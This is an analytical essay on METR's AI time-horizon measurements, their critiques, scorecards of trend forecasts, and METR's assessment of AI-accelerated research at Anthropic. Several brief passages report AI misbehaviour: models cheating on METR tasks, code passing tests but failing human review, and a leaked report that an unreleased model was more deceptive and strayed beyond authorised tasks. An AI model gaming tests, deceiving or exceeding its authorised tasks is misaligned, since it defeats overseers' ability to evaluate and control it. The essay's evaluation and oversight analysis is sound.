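METR largely accepts the point. In a January note, it says developers can turn anything a computer can grade into training material. To avoid overestimating real-world ability, METR would need gradable tasks more realistic than those developers train on, which it admits is hard. METR also mostly writes tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within a year or two, which could bias the selection even if each task is fair.

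Others object to the conditions under which people did the tasks. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* notes that METR chose HCAST tasks that need only text and that a model can solve by typing commands. The paid testers worked in the same restricted environment, with as little background as the models. This set-up removes much of the advantage people have over language models when they can use their eyes and their knowledge of a project.

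METR replies that the comparison is fair because people and models get the same instructions and tools. It concedes that its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need in their own job, and that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people it hired. These answers support comparing models with a newly hired contractor, but not with someone who has spent five years in the same team.

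The most fundamental objection is to using human time to measure AI ability. According to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, METR hopes to create an “omnibenchmark” that could measure almost any model on almost any task in units of human time. Such a benchmark would work only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI.

Nguyen and Fithian found that the time a human needs for one of METR's software tasks predicts its difficulty well overall. The main exception is between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty stays roughly flat as human time increases. They also estimated each model's ability from its successes and failures, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with human time. After rescaling, these ability scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart therefore seems to show real differences in ability between models, even where the figures in minutes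 are misleading.

Outside that task set, the time a task takes a human is often only weakly related to whether AI succeeds at it. METR found little correlation between the two on questions about videos. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same on a wide range of economically relevant tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that the price of a job didn't predict whether a model could do it. Price should be a decent guide to an engineer's hours, and METR's January note says its author still doesn't know why it didn't predict success on those jobs.

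### Passing the test and doing the job

METR's own follow-up work supports the critics' point about realism. METR found that agents succeed substantially less often when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. For example, METR (2025) ran an agent on a few real programming tasks from an experiment with open-source developers. The agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed manual review.

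Even a modest rejection rate can shorten a time horizon a lot when a model's success rate falls slowly with task length. Suppose reviewers rejected a quarter of the Opus 4.6 solutions that passed the tests, regardless of task length. To have half of its work accepted, the model would have to pass the tests two thirds of the time, and on METR's curve it does that only for tasks shorter than about 3.7 hours. If reviewers rejected half of the passing solutions, as maintainers did with roughly half of the code that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, there would be no task length at which half of the model's work was accepted.

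These figures are only an illustration, because nobody has reviewed Opus 4.6's solutions to METR's tasks in this way. But they show that the choice between automatic and human grading can matter more than all the statistical corrections in the table.

### What TH2 changed

TH2 was mainly meant to address the shortage of long tasks. It includes much longer tasks, so the best models should fail often enough for METR to find their limits. As late as October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian had thought it would be difficult to extend the method beyond 30 hours.

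Human completion times are hard to collect for long tasks. If two people each did 50 tasks of 32 hours, they would need 3,200 hours, more than all the human attempts in METR's original study took. Newsroom America describes the new task lengths as estimates, so TH2 probably relies on estimates for its longest tasks at least as much as TH1.1 did. If METR's estimates are still accurate only to within about a factor of four, using more long tasks will average out the random errors, but it won't correct any general tendency to overestimate how long such projects take.

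Difficulty also may not keep rising with human time at the same rate beyond 30 hours. A 100-hour task might be much harder for AI than a 50-hour one, or barely harder if the second 50 hours involve the same kind of work as the first. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots that would show this. Kinniment and colleagues include time-horizon diagnostics and a section of robustness checks in their report on TH2.

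TH2's more open-ended tasks partly address the complaint about realism, but the headline figure still mostly reflects work that a program can check. Longer tasks also don't stop models from cheating, and may give them more opportunities to do so.

Changing the task set creates another problem, because METR can't retest every old model. When it moved to TH1.1, METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had horizons under TH1. Some of the other 19 were no longer available, and others would have needed major changes to the scaffold. The new estimates were mostly within the old confidence intervals, but the long-run trend still combines results from different tests.

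### Why the trend is sturdier

An error that makes every horizon too long by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. It only changes the date at which AI reaches a given horizon:

shift in date = doubling time × log₂(size of the error)

The factor of 2.3 in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis is about 1.2 doublings, which shifts the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by about eight months if the horizon doubles every seven months, and by a little over four if it doubles every 3.6 months. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) made the same argument for a tenfold error, which would move the date by about two years. With the newer doubling time of 3.6 months, the date would move by one year. A tenfold error would make a single horizon estimate almost useless, but a government preparing for what AI might do in five years could tolerate it.

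Random errors have little effect on the long-run trend because it covers nearly twelve doublings. METR wrote in its January note that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's true horizon was half a second or three seconds. The choice of curve isn't decisive either. According to one reply to *How to game the METR plot*, many other curves also give exponential growth.

Errors that grow with the length of the task matter more. If METR's times were correct for the shortest tasks but gradually became twice as long as they should be at the top of the range, one of those twelve doublings would not be real, and the true doubling time would be only about 9% longer than the published one. The effect would be larger if the whole error lay between one hour and 16 hours, where METR has relied more and more on estimates. That range covers only four doublings, so if one of them is not real, a published doubling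 time of 3.6 months should be 4.8 months.

No human has been timed on most of the longer tasks, so METR could have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025. METR's January note credits this point to a colleague, Tom Cunningham. The evidence for fast recent growth is therefore considerably weaker than the evidence for growth over the whole period since 2019, even though more people quote the recent figure.

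ErnestScribbler describes a possible bias in the opposite direction. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the times for those tasks would be too short relative to those for easy ones, and the published trend would understate progress. Only METR has the data to test this, and ErnestScribbler has asked for it.

More accurate measurements of how long tasks take people can't fix the bias shash42 described. Developers train their models on tasks that a computer can check, and METR's horizons come mostly from tasks of the same kind, which can make models look better than they are at ordinary work. If the exaggeration were the same for every model, say tenfold, it wouldn't affect the trend. But developers have greatly expanded this kind of training since 2024, so the exaggeration could be growing.

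Suppose the factor by which published horizons exaggerate the horizon for ordinary work doubles every year. A published horizon that doubles every 3.6 months doubles about 3.3 times a year, and one of those doublings would come from the growing exaggeration. The horizon for ordinary work would then double about every five months. Refitting the curve or adding more tasks of the same type wouldn't reveal the error, because all the recent models have had the kind of training that causes it.

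METR's comparison of test scores with maintainers' decisions was too imprecise to show whether the gap between them is widening. Naam's ratios between inferred METR horizons and horizons on companies' internal work can't show it either, because they don't track the same comparison over time. Finding out would require repeating such a comparison regularly, using real work and human graders.

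## How well trend extrapolations have done

If the trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon, it should be useful for forecasting. The calculation takes one line. If the best model today has a horizon of h₀, the best model t months later should have a horizon of

h = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

where d is the doubling time in months. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, and METR estimated its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. The table projects that figure forward at METR's original doubling time, at TH1.1's rate for models since 2023, and at the rate METR reported in November 2026.

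| Doubling time | September 2026 (10 months later) | December 2026 (13 months later) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 13 hours | 17 hours |
| 4.3 months | 24 hours | 39 hours |
| 3.6 months | 33 hours | 59 hours |

METR's latest results, as Faisal relays them, put GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, or 40 hours. The model came out in September, so the fair comparison is with the middle column, not with the nearly identical 39 hours in the last column. All three projections in the middle column are too low, the seven-month one by a factor of three.

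Going from 4 hours 49 minutes to 40 hours is just over three doublings, or one every 3.3 months. The starting figure was uncertain, and true values of 3.5 and 6.5 hours would give doubling times of 2.8 and 3.8 months. For the seven-month pace to have held, Opus 4.5 would have needed a horizon of about 15 hours. METR also changed its task set between the two measurements, which makes them harder to compare. But the previous change raised GPT-5's horizon by only 55%, and a much larger effect would be needed to bring the results back in line with a seven-month doubling time.

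A forecaster using what METR had published by the end of January 2026 could have predicted its September figure to within a third. For models since 2024, the original tasks gave a doubling time of 3.6 months and TH1.1 gave 2.9 months. The 2.9-month doubling time would have predicted a time horizon of 53 hours for September. One of the two projections is too high and the other too low.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

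Cotra published a forecast on 14 January 2026 and withdrew it seven weeks later. Task horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra thought the faster recent pace might be real and set a higher median forecast of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

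Then METR measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra gave less weight to this rough figure than to the model's success on most of METR's longest tasks, four of which it solved reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler from very precise specifications, work that would take a person weeks or months. With ten months of the year left, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December, and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by then.

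GPT-6 Astra reached the 80th percentile of the January forecast more than three months early. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be nearly 80 hours at the end of December. The January median would then be too low by a factor of more than three, and the March guess slightly too high. The January forecast stayed too close to the long-run trend. Its median of 24 hours corresponds to a doubling every five or six months, slower than either of METR's estimates for models since 2023.

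### Predicting METR's results from other tests

METR needs at least a week or two to measure a model's time horizon, so some forecasters have tried to estimate it sooner from other benchmarks. In February 2026, one of them added four newer tests to the Epoch Capabilities Index and fitted a line between the extended index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, using eight models from 2025. The line matched the horizons of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 very well, but both were among the models used to fit it.

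For Opus 4.6 the method gave a very high figure, mainly because of the model's score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles. The forecaster suspected that Anthropic had chosen which scores to publish and settled on 8.7 hours. The forecaster's Twitter followers had guessed 7.9 hours. METR first estimated 14.5 hours, two thirds above the forecaster's guess, and later corrected this to 12 hours, still 38% above the guess.

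The method was also unstable, as adding one new model reversed the order of two others. Google published a long list of scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro soon afterwards, which changed the software's estimates of how hard two of the benchmarks were and moved GPT-5.3-Codex slightly ahead of Opus 4.6. Still, the 8.7-hour guess lies well inside METR's confidence interval, so it would be harsh to call it wrong.

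In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd made a similar conversion for Claude Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's own version of the capability index. That version had tracked METR's horizons well and probably contains more programming and agent tasks than Epoch's. It implied a 50% horizon of around 40 hours and an 80% horizon of around 6 hours. METR measured the 50% horizon at about 17 hours, though its interval included Todd's 40-hour figure. Todd had also pointed out that METR's longest task took only 30 hours, so the test couldn't have confirmed a 40-hour horizon.

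Forecasters sometimes get no answer at all, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating kept METR (2026) from settling on a horizon.

### Forecasts of a jump in 2025

*AI 2027* is a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI systems soon complete tasks that would take people years. One of its curves shows time horizons growing faster than exponentially. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, readers checked the scenario in replies to a post in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, while the curve, according to one reply, reached four hours by the end of that year.

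Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Even the highest estimate from METR's alternative curves would be well below four hours. If the 80% horizon has doubled every 3.6 months since then, the best models reached four hours around August 2026, about eight months later than predicted.

*AI 2027* forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from about 64% when it was published to 85% by the end of August 2025. The actual score was about 75%, so models had made roughly half the expected gain. Part of that gain was probably unachievable. If OpenAI's later audit is right about the number of faulty problems, a model without inside knowledge couldn't have scored much above 84%. But the best models were nine points below that ceiling, so faults in the benchmark don't explain the miss.

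Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had also seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, as companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) says this might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and Greenblatt concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but without very large jumps. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later, so forecasts of the horizon that were three or four times too high were only six to eight months early, a much smaller mistake for anyone planning around the date.

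The gap looks far larger against companies' internal work. Naam calculates that the 80% horizon in the original *AI 2027* scenario is 111 times the level OpenAI reports for tasks its own staff assign, and 114 times Google's. The corresponding ratios for METR horizons inferred from ECI scores are about a third as large, so *AI 2027* was about three times too high on the kind of measure it was meant to predict, much the same error as in 2025. The rest of the gap comes from the difference between METR-style tasks and ordinary research work.

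Naam's estimate for the frontier, converted from ECI scores, is an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. This may be too high, and METR has not measured an 80% horizon that long. METR's 50% horizon for GPT-6 Astra, released that month, is about 40 hours. In METR's data the 80% horizon has usually been four to ten times shorter than the 50% one, which would put Astra's 80% horizon at 4 to 10 hours. Much of the 133-fold gap that Naam finds between the frontier and OpenAI's internal work may therefore come from the conversion.

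### Counting models above a compute threshold

Forecasts of training compute are harder to score, because outsiders have to estimate the outcome too. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, predicted how many released models would exceed various thresholds. They projected the world's total AI computing to grow about 4.1 times a year, assumed that 40% of it would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and divided that share between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. These are their medians, with 90% ranges in brackets:

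| Threshold | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 23 (18–27) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 0 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 | 0 | 2 (0–5) |

Epoch counted 24 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, one more than the forecast's median. This is a reasonable test because the only 2024 data the forecast used was the size of that year's largest model. By mid-2025 Epoch's list had grown to 33, already within the forecast range for the end of that year and on course for a total near the median, though eight of those models had no compute estimate.

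Epoch estimates that Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 had passed the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold by July 2025, and the hardware evidence indicates that GPT-4.5 had too. These models brought the count to the low end of the forecast's range for 2025 with five months left in the year.

The forecast looks worst at 10²⁷ FLOP. Its median is two models of that size by the end of 2026, but the largest run Epoch knew of in September was still Grok 4, at half that size. The forecast's range includes zero, so it hasn't clearly failed. At least one developer, Anthropic, had enough chips for a run that large, and Epoch may lack the evidence to identify one.

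The assumption about training may also be too generous. OpenAI used less than 36% of its 2024 compute to train the models it released, according to Epoch's breakdown of its spending. If other companies divide their compute similarly, the forecast will tend to predict too many large models.

A month later, Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Its median is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts extrapolate from Epoch's database, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Epoch describes its projection as a count of models that would qualify for that database, so a regulator who needs to know how many such models exist has no way to check its accuracy.

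### Which way the errors run

For time horizons, the misses go both ways:

| Forecast | Predicted | Measured | Predicted ÷ measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast scenario for August 2025 | 8 hours | 2 hours 17 minutes | 3.5 |
| *AI 2027*, 80% horizon, end of 2025 | 4 hours | About 70 minutes, in February 2026 | At least 3.4 |
| Cotra, end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 40 hours, by September | At most 0.6 |
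| Guess from benchmarks, Opus 4.6 | 8.7 hours | 12 hours | 0.7 |
| Todd, Mythos Preview | 40 hours | About 17 hours | 2.4 |

Forecasters who expected growth to speed up sharply in 2025 were too high, and Cotra, who stayed near the long-run average, was too low. A steady exponential at the pace since 2024 would have been more accurate than either. The pattern is suggestive, but these few forecasts are a poor sample for estimating a general bias, because people chose to publish and argue about them and several rely on the same METR data.

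Extrapolating from a very short period has also failed. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. Between o3 and that model, horizons had grown at about the old pace, doubling roughly every seven months. At that pace, the first eight-hour horizon would have come in October 2026. But Opus 4.5 came out the same month with a horizon almost twice as long, and Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026.

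### When the measurement is at fault

A forecast can miss because the trend changed or because one of the measurements was wrong, and the two are easy to confuse over a single year. Greenblatt estimated in August 2025 that horizons had been doubling about every 135 days that year. Starting from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, that rate gives about 18 hours for September 2026, less than half of METR's figure of 40 hours. METR later re-estimated GPT-5 at 3 hours 34 minutes with the TH1.1 tasks, and from there the same rate gives about 28 hours. The change of test removes more than half of the apparent error, measured in doublings.

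A systematic error in the human times, which ErnestScribbler put at up to a factor of 2.3, cancels if it is the same at both ends of a forecast. If a new task set introduces or removes it, a forecaster could mistake it for a change in the trend. Two projections that start from the same horizon, with doubling times d₁ and d₂, differ after t months by a factor of

2^(t/d₁ − t/d₂)

Extrapolations with doubling times of 3.6 and 7 months differ by a factor of 2.3 after about nine months. With 3.6 and 4.3 months, reaching that difference takes more than two years, so the 2026 results can't settle which of those two doubling times is right.

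Measurement error matters much less over three years. A doubling time of 3.6 months then gives a horizon 29 times as long as a doubling time of seven months, and no plausible error in timing the tasks would hide that difference.

Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, which complicates longer extrapolations. A trend fitted partly to models with horizons in that range should overestimate later growth. But horizons kept growing quickly above 30 minutes, suggesting that the underlying improvement has been at least as fast as the older figures implied.

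### Why growth might slow

The most concrete argument for a slowdown is that companies could expand reinforcement learning so quickly only because it started as a tiny share of their training compute. If this one-off expansion caused the fast growth in task horizons since 2024, horizons should return to doubling about every seven months.

People who argued this at the start of 2026 expected the slowdown to begin in 2026 or 2027. It doesn't seem to have begun by September, when the seven-month pace would have given a horizon of 13 hours. Epoch had also expected companies to need larger training runs again by about then. If no company has done a training run larger than Grok 4's, they must have found other ways to make progress, and the argument was wrong about the mechanism as well as the date.

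Total computing power will hit limits later. In Epoch's median scenario, the hardware for the largest training run costs $200 billion in 2030, and that cost then grows by only 20% a year because power and chips are scarce. In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they have already begun and investment levels off at $30 billion. Epoch's scenarios estimate how many models pass a threshold, but not how much a slowdown in compute would slow capabilities.

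The past curve can't show where such a limit lies. METR tried several shapes on its data from 2019 to early 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that shoots up to infinity at a fixed date. It doesn't use an S-curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, so small changes in the data would produce wildly different ceilings. The reason is visible in the equation. With a ceiling L, a midpoint t₀ and a growth rate k, an S-curve is

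h = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the equation becomes

h ≈ L × e^(−kt₀) × e^(kt)

which is an ordinary exponential. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, raising the ceiling tenfold and moving the midpoint one year later leaves this early part of the curve unchanged. METR's data could fit a trend that levels off at a month of human work, or at ten months, almost equally well.

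### Why growth might speed up

AI systems that help with AI research could make the next systems arrive sooner. Todd tried to estimate how large this effect was in the spring of 2026. The median estimate among Anthropic's researchers was that Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive, and Mythos Preview four times as productive. Todd doubted this, partly because METR had found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Greenblatt's estimate for Mythos was 1.6 times.

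More productive researchers still need computers to run their experiments, so overall progress speeds up by less than their productivity rises. Todd calculates that a 1.6-fold gain in productivity makes AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic estimated that even a fourfold gain would less than double the pace. An acceleration of 1.2 times would shorten a doubling time of 4.3 months to 3.6, the same as the difference between METR's January and November estimates. Nobody could distinguish an effect that small from a change in the tasks. A larger effect at one company might be visible, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports one, though METR is uncertain about its cause.

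Todd also listed signs of an acceleration to watch for. Compute prices have kept rising, from around $2 per H100-hour in the spring to about $4.50 in Google's contract with SpaceX. Anthropic's revenue has kept growing very fast, and in the third quarter of 2026 alone it was nearly four times the 2025 total. Claude Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the ECI trend in November. All three fit an acceleration, but strong demand and scarce chips would also raise prices and revenue, and in November Epoch changed how it calculates the ECI.

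A different argument holds that growth should speed up even without any help from AI researchers. A model that has learned to plan and correct its own mistakes over several weeks may need little more to work for several months. Each doubling would then take less time than the last. If the first took four months and each later one took 10% less, the total would be

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

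and the horizon would become infinite in a little over three years. A reader of Todd's article objected that people don't learn this way. A junior programmer who can finish a feature in a few weeks isn't automatically ready to lead a large project for years. This seems a fair objection to the extreme version, though a milder acceleration could still happen.

Cotra gives a reason to expect at least the measured time horizons to grow faster. A one-hour task is nearly impossible to divide among several people, but a month-long software project usually contains many smaller pieces. An AI that can reliably do two weeks of work might handle projects of almost any size by assigning the pieces to copies of itself. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since breaking up a six-month project precisely enough might itself take two months. A colleague proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long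 a large team would need to complete it. Solo and team times were nearly the same for METR's tasks up to about 20 hours, but the gap should widen quickly for longer tasks. If so, horizons measured in solo time would start to grow faster than exponentially in early 2026.

Task horizons don't appear to be growing faster yet. They rose from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in September, which is one doubling every four months, no faster than before. The uncertainty in both figures could hide a moderate acceleration. In the example above, three doublings take 10.8 months instead of 12, and METR's present measurements are far too rough to detect that difference.

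## Unreleased models and checks from inside

Almost all the horizon and index scores behind these forecasts come from models that outsiders could use. A developer's best model may be weeks or months ahead of those. If AI is speeding up research inside the companies, the effect will appear first in models that nobody outside can test.

### How late the public finds out

The delay between a model's first internal use and its first public horizon estimate is easiest to measure for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had the model by late February 2026. METR tested an early version in March, Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, and METR published its very uncertain estimate of a 17-hour horizon in May. The delay was therefore at least nine weeks, even though METR had early access.

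OpenAI's mathematics model is harder to date. Its 700 or so manuscripts show what it could do by 6 October 2026, but OpenAI may have had the proofs for weeks before publishing them, and the model for longer. Nobody outside the company could run it on FrontierMath or METR's tasks, so there was no score to add to either public record.

A delay of fixed length hides more when progress is faster:

hidden progress ≈ delay × rate of progress

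At 15 ECI points a year, roughly the pace since 2024, a nine-week release delay leaves 2.6 points of progress out of public view. At twice that pace, the gap is 5.2 points, about a quarter of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that if an unreleased model is helping to build its successor, any outside oversight would have to happen during the delay.

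### System cards, risk reports and leaks

A system card usually comes out with the model it describes, so it contains little information about unreleased models. Anthropic's cards are a partial exception because they estimate the company's own rate of progress. Anthropic measures this with the AECI, its in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it can apply to models that Epoch has never seen.

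Along with Mythos Preview, Anthropic published estimates of how much its progress had sped up. The estimates depended heavily on where Anthropic placed the break between slower and faster growth. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. With the break at Opus 4.6, less than three months later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3, but this second estimate depends on little more than Mythos Preview. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports lower figures from later system cards, about 1.7 times with one of the small Haiku models and at least 1.5 times with Opus 5.5 in September.

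Risk reports also cover models that a company has only used internally. Anthropic's August 2026 report assessed the models the company had on 15 July. The report has a public version and a more detailed private one, and only invited reviewers can compare the two.

Press leaks fill some of the remaining gaps, mostly by revealing that a model exists and has problems. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

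This leak is much better than most because an OpenAI executive is on record. Outsiders learned from it that OpenAI had GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model than GPT-6 Astra, in September, and why customers weren't getting it. But the leak didn't include a benchmark score or a compute figure, so analysts couldn't place the model on any public scale. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead, so GPT-6.1 Astra is missing from the public record.

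### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best check on outside estimates is a high-access assessment, in which a developer shows an outside body its internal data and lets it question staff. METR carried one out at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether Anthropic's internal capabilities were growing faster than before, and how much of any speed-up was due to AI.

A small team did the work, and interviewed roughly 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic also supplied:

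- benchmark scores for released and unreleased models
- metrics from pretraining and reinforcement learning, with the compute used for each
- staffing data and employee surveys
- its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its research
- forecasts of how a future model would perform

Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models and was not given the opportunity. It was therefore checking Anthropic's measurements and explanations, and could not have noticed, for example, if an internal model performed worse than its scores suggested.

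Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR took no payment for the assessment, although companies give it free model access that also supports its own research and engineering. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, which gave it a reason to want a reputable outsider's approval, though perhaps also to look as if it was improving quickly.

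### About twice the old pace

Most of the METR team concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task is one that a program or a language model can grade.

The team wasn't unanimous, and METR said it wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Several calculations feed into the public part of the case:

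| Calculation | Rate compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times |
| Interval from uncertainty in the models' scores | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow because it doesn't account for METR's uncertainty about the choice of models. The wider range comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, which raises the question of whether equal steps on the index represent equal gains in capability. Most alternatives fitted the data about as well as the main analysis, so the benchmarks alone can't rule out a speed-up of only 10%.

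METR also noted that Anthropic had made fairly slow progress for a while before late 2025. That slow baseline makes later progress look faster. The finding may not extend to messier work, where models did worst in METR's other tests.

### One jump or a steeper line

Mythos Preview alone could account for the whole change, because it was so much better than earlier Claude models. Leaked material had described its tier, under the name Capybara, as larger than Anthropic's Opus models. Introducing a bigger model produces a one-time jump, after which progress can continue at the old rate, whereas faster research makes the trend steeper, so the gap from the old trend keeps growing.

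Mowshowitz concedes that a single jump at Mythos Preview was a defensible reading of the public models alone. METR's chart added several unreleased models that continued above the old trend, which makes a single jump much less plausible. METR dated models by the day they became available to most Anthropic employees, because some never had a launch date.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with Claude's help and found that the points also fit quite well with both a jump at Mythos Preview and a steeper slope after it, 1.63 times the old one. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to put it to use, gives 1.69. dprkay's best guess is that Anthropic had reached twice the old pace by the autumn, after running at about 1.5 times for much of 2026. These fits were made by eye and by AI to a handful of points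 with large error bars. They don't contradict METR's figure of 1.9, but they show how much that figure depends on treating the change as a single bend.

The same chart gives some evidence of how far internal models are ahead of public ones. Two unreleased models each have the same date as a public model and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. dprkay takes each pair to be versions of the same underlying model. At the recent rate of about 29 points a year, the difference equals about three weeks of progress. That gap is small, but it doesn't include any delay before the public gets either version.

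### The same year in Epoch's index

In September 2026, Epoch's public trend line still had reasoning models improving at a single rate of 14 points a year since 2024, with no change of slope in October 2025.

The records do suggest some acceleration. GPT-5, whose score is fixed at 150, came out in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. The gain of 24 points in fifteen months is about 19 a year, or 1.4 times Epoch's rate. Starting instead from the best score in November 2025, about 153, gives 21 points in a year and a ratio of 1.5. Both ratios are high estimates, because they end on a model well above the trend and because Epoch changed its method that month.

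This is close to the 1.4 that METR got when it included other developers' models. The most likely reason that Anthropic's own ratio is higher is that the company was catching up, which required it to improve faster than the frontier. Models from Google and OpenAI led Epoch's index at the end of 2025, and a Claude model was at the top by early November 2026. Anthropic's index may also contain more of the programming and agent tasks that its models are good at.

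METR's public time horizons are weaker evidence. From Opus 4.5 to GPT-6 Astra, they doubled about every 3.3 months, which is 1.3 times as fast as the TH1.1 trend since 2023 but slower than the trend since 2024. If the index and the logarithm of the horizon rise together, as they have in the past, doubling the index's pace should halve the horizon's doubling time. No speedup of that size had appeared by September.

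By November, an outsider using only Epoch's and METR's public numbers could have said that the frontier was probably moving somewhat faster than in 2025, but would have had no good grounds for saying it was moving twice as fast.

### How much of it was AI

METR could confidently rule out faster growth in Anthropic's training compute as the explanation for the acceleration, because it had seen how much compute Anthropic used for training over time. Outsiders could not have established this from spending or satellite images.

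How much of the speed-up came from AI was much less certain. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. By October 2026, its subjective estimate was that AI assistance caused about 80% of the speed-up. If that is right, Anthropic would have been working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, instead of twice.

Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the share. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Of the eleven researchers quoted in the report, dprkay counts two who mentioned hiring and a third who favoured a non-AI factor that Anthropic had redacted. Readers may therefore be unable to see the main alternative to METR's explanation.

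Anthropic also ran informal polls on its internal Slack, in which staff voted with emoji. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and people tend to overestimate such effects. But a very large gain for researchers is more plausible than it sounds, because most of it would not translate into faster improvement of the models.

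Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reason. Cotra is at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted parts. A model's capability depends on its training compute and on how efficiently the developer uses it. If c is the yearly growth in the logarithm of compute, and e the yearly growth in the logarithm of efficiency, overall progress is c + e. To double that while compute grows as before, efficiency has to grow faster by a factor of

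(2(c + e) − c) / e = 2 + c/e

Epoch estimates that compute grows about fivefold a year and efficiency about sixfold, so c is 1.61, e is 1.79, and the factor is 2.9. Cotra gets 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because some of the speed-up may have other causes.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that

research output ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

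With the same compute, doubling the output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Useful ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Researchers now use them up faster, so the gain has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra's final estimate is a gain of perhaps tenfold, close to the figure of 12 in the polls.

The agreement is weak confirmation. Under the same formulas, a twelvefold gain in researcher productivity makes overall progress 2.3 times as fast, before the harder ideas are counted, and a fourfold gain makes it 1.5 times as fast. Both are well within METR's range. Since the benchmarks can't separate 1.5 from 2.3, an observer can't use them to tell whether AI makes a researcher at Anthropic four times as productive or twelve. The formulas also assume for convenience that labour and compute matter equally, and Epoch's efficiency figure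 is among its least certain.

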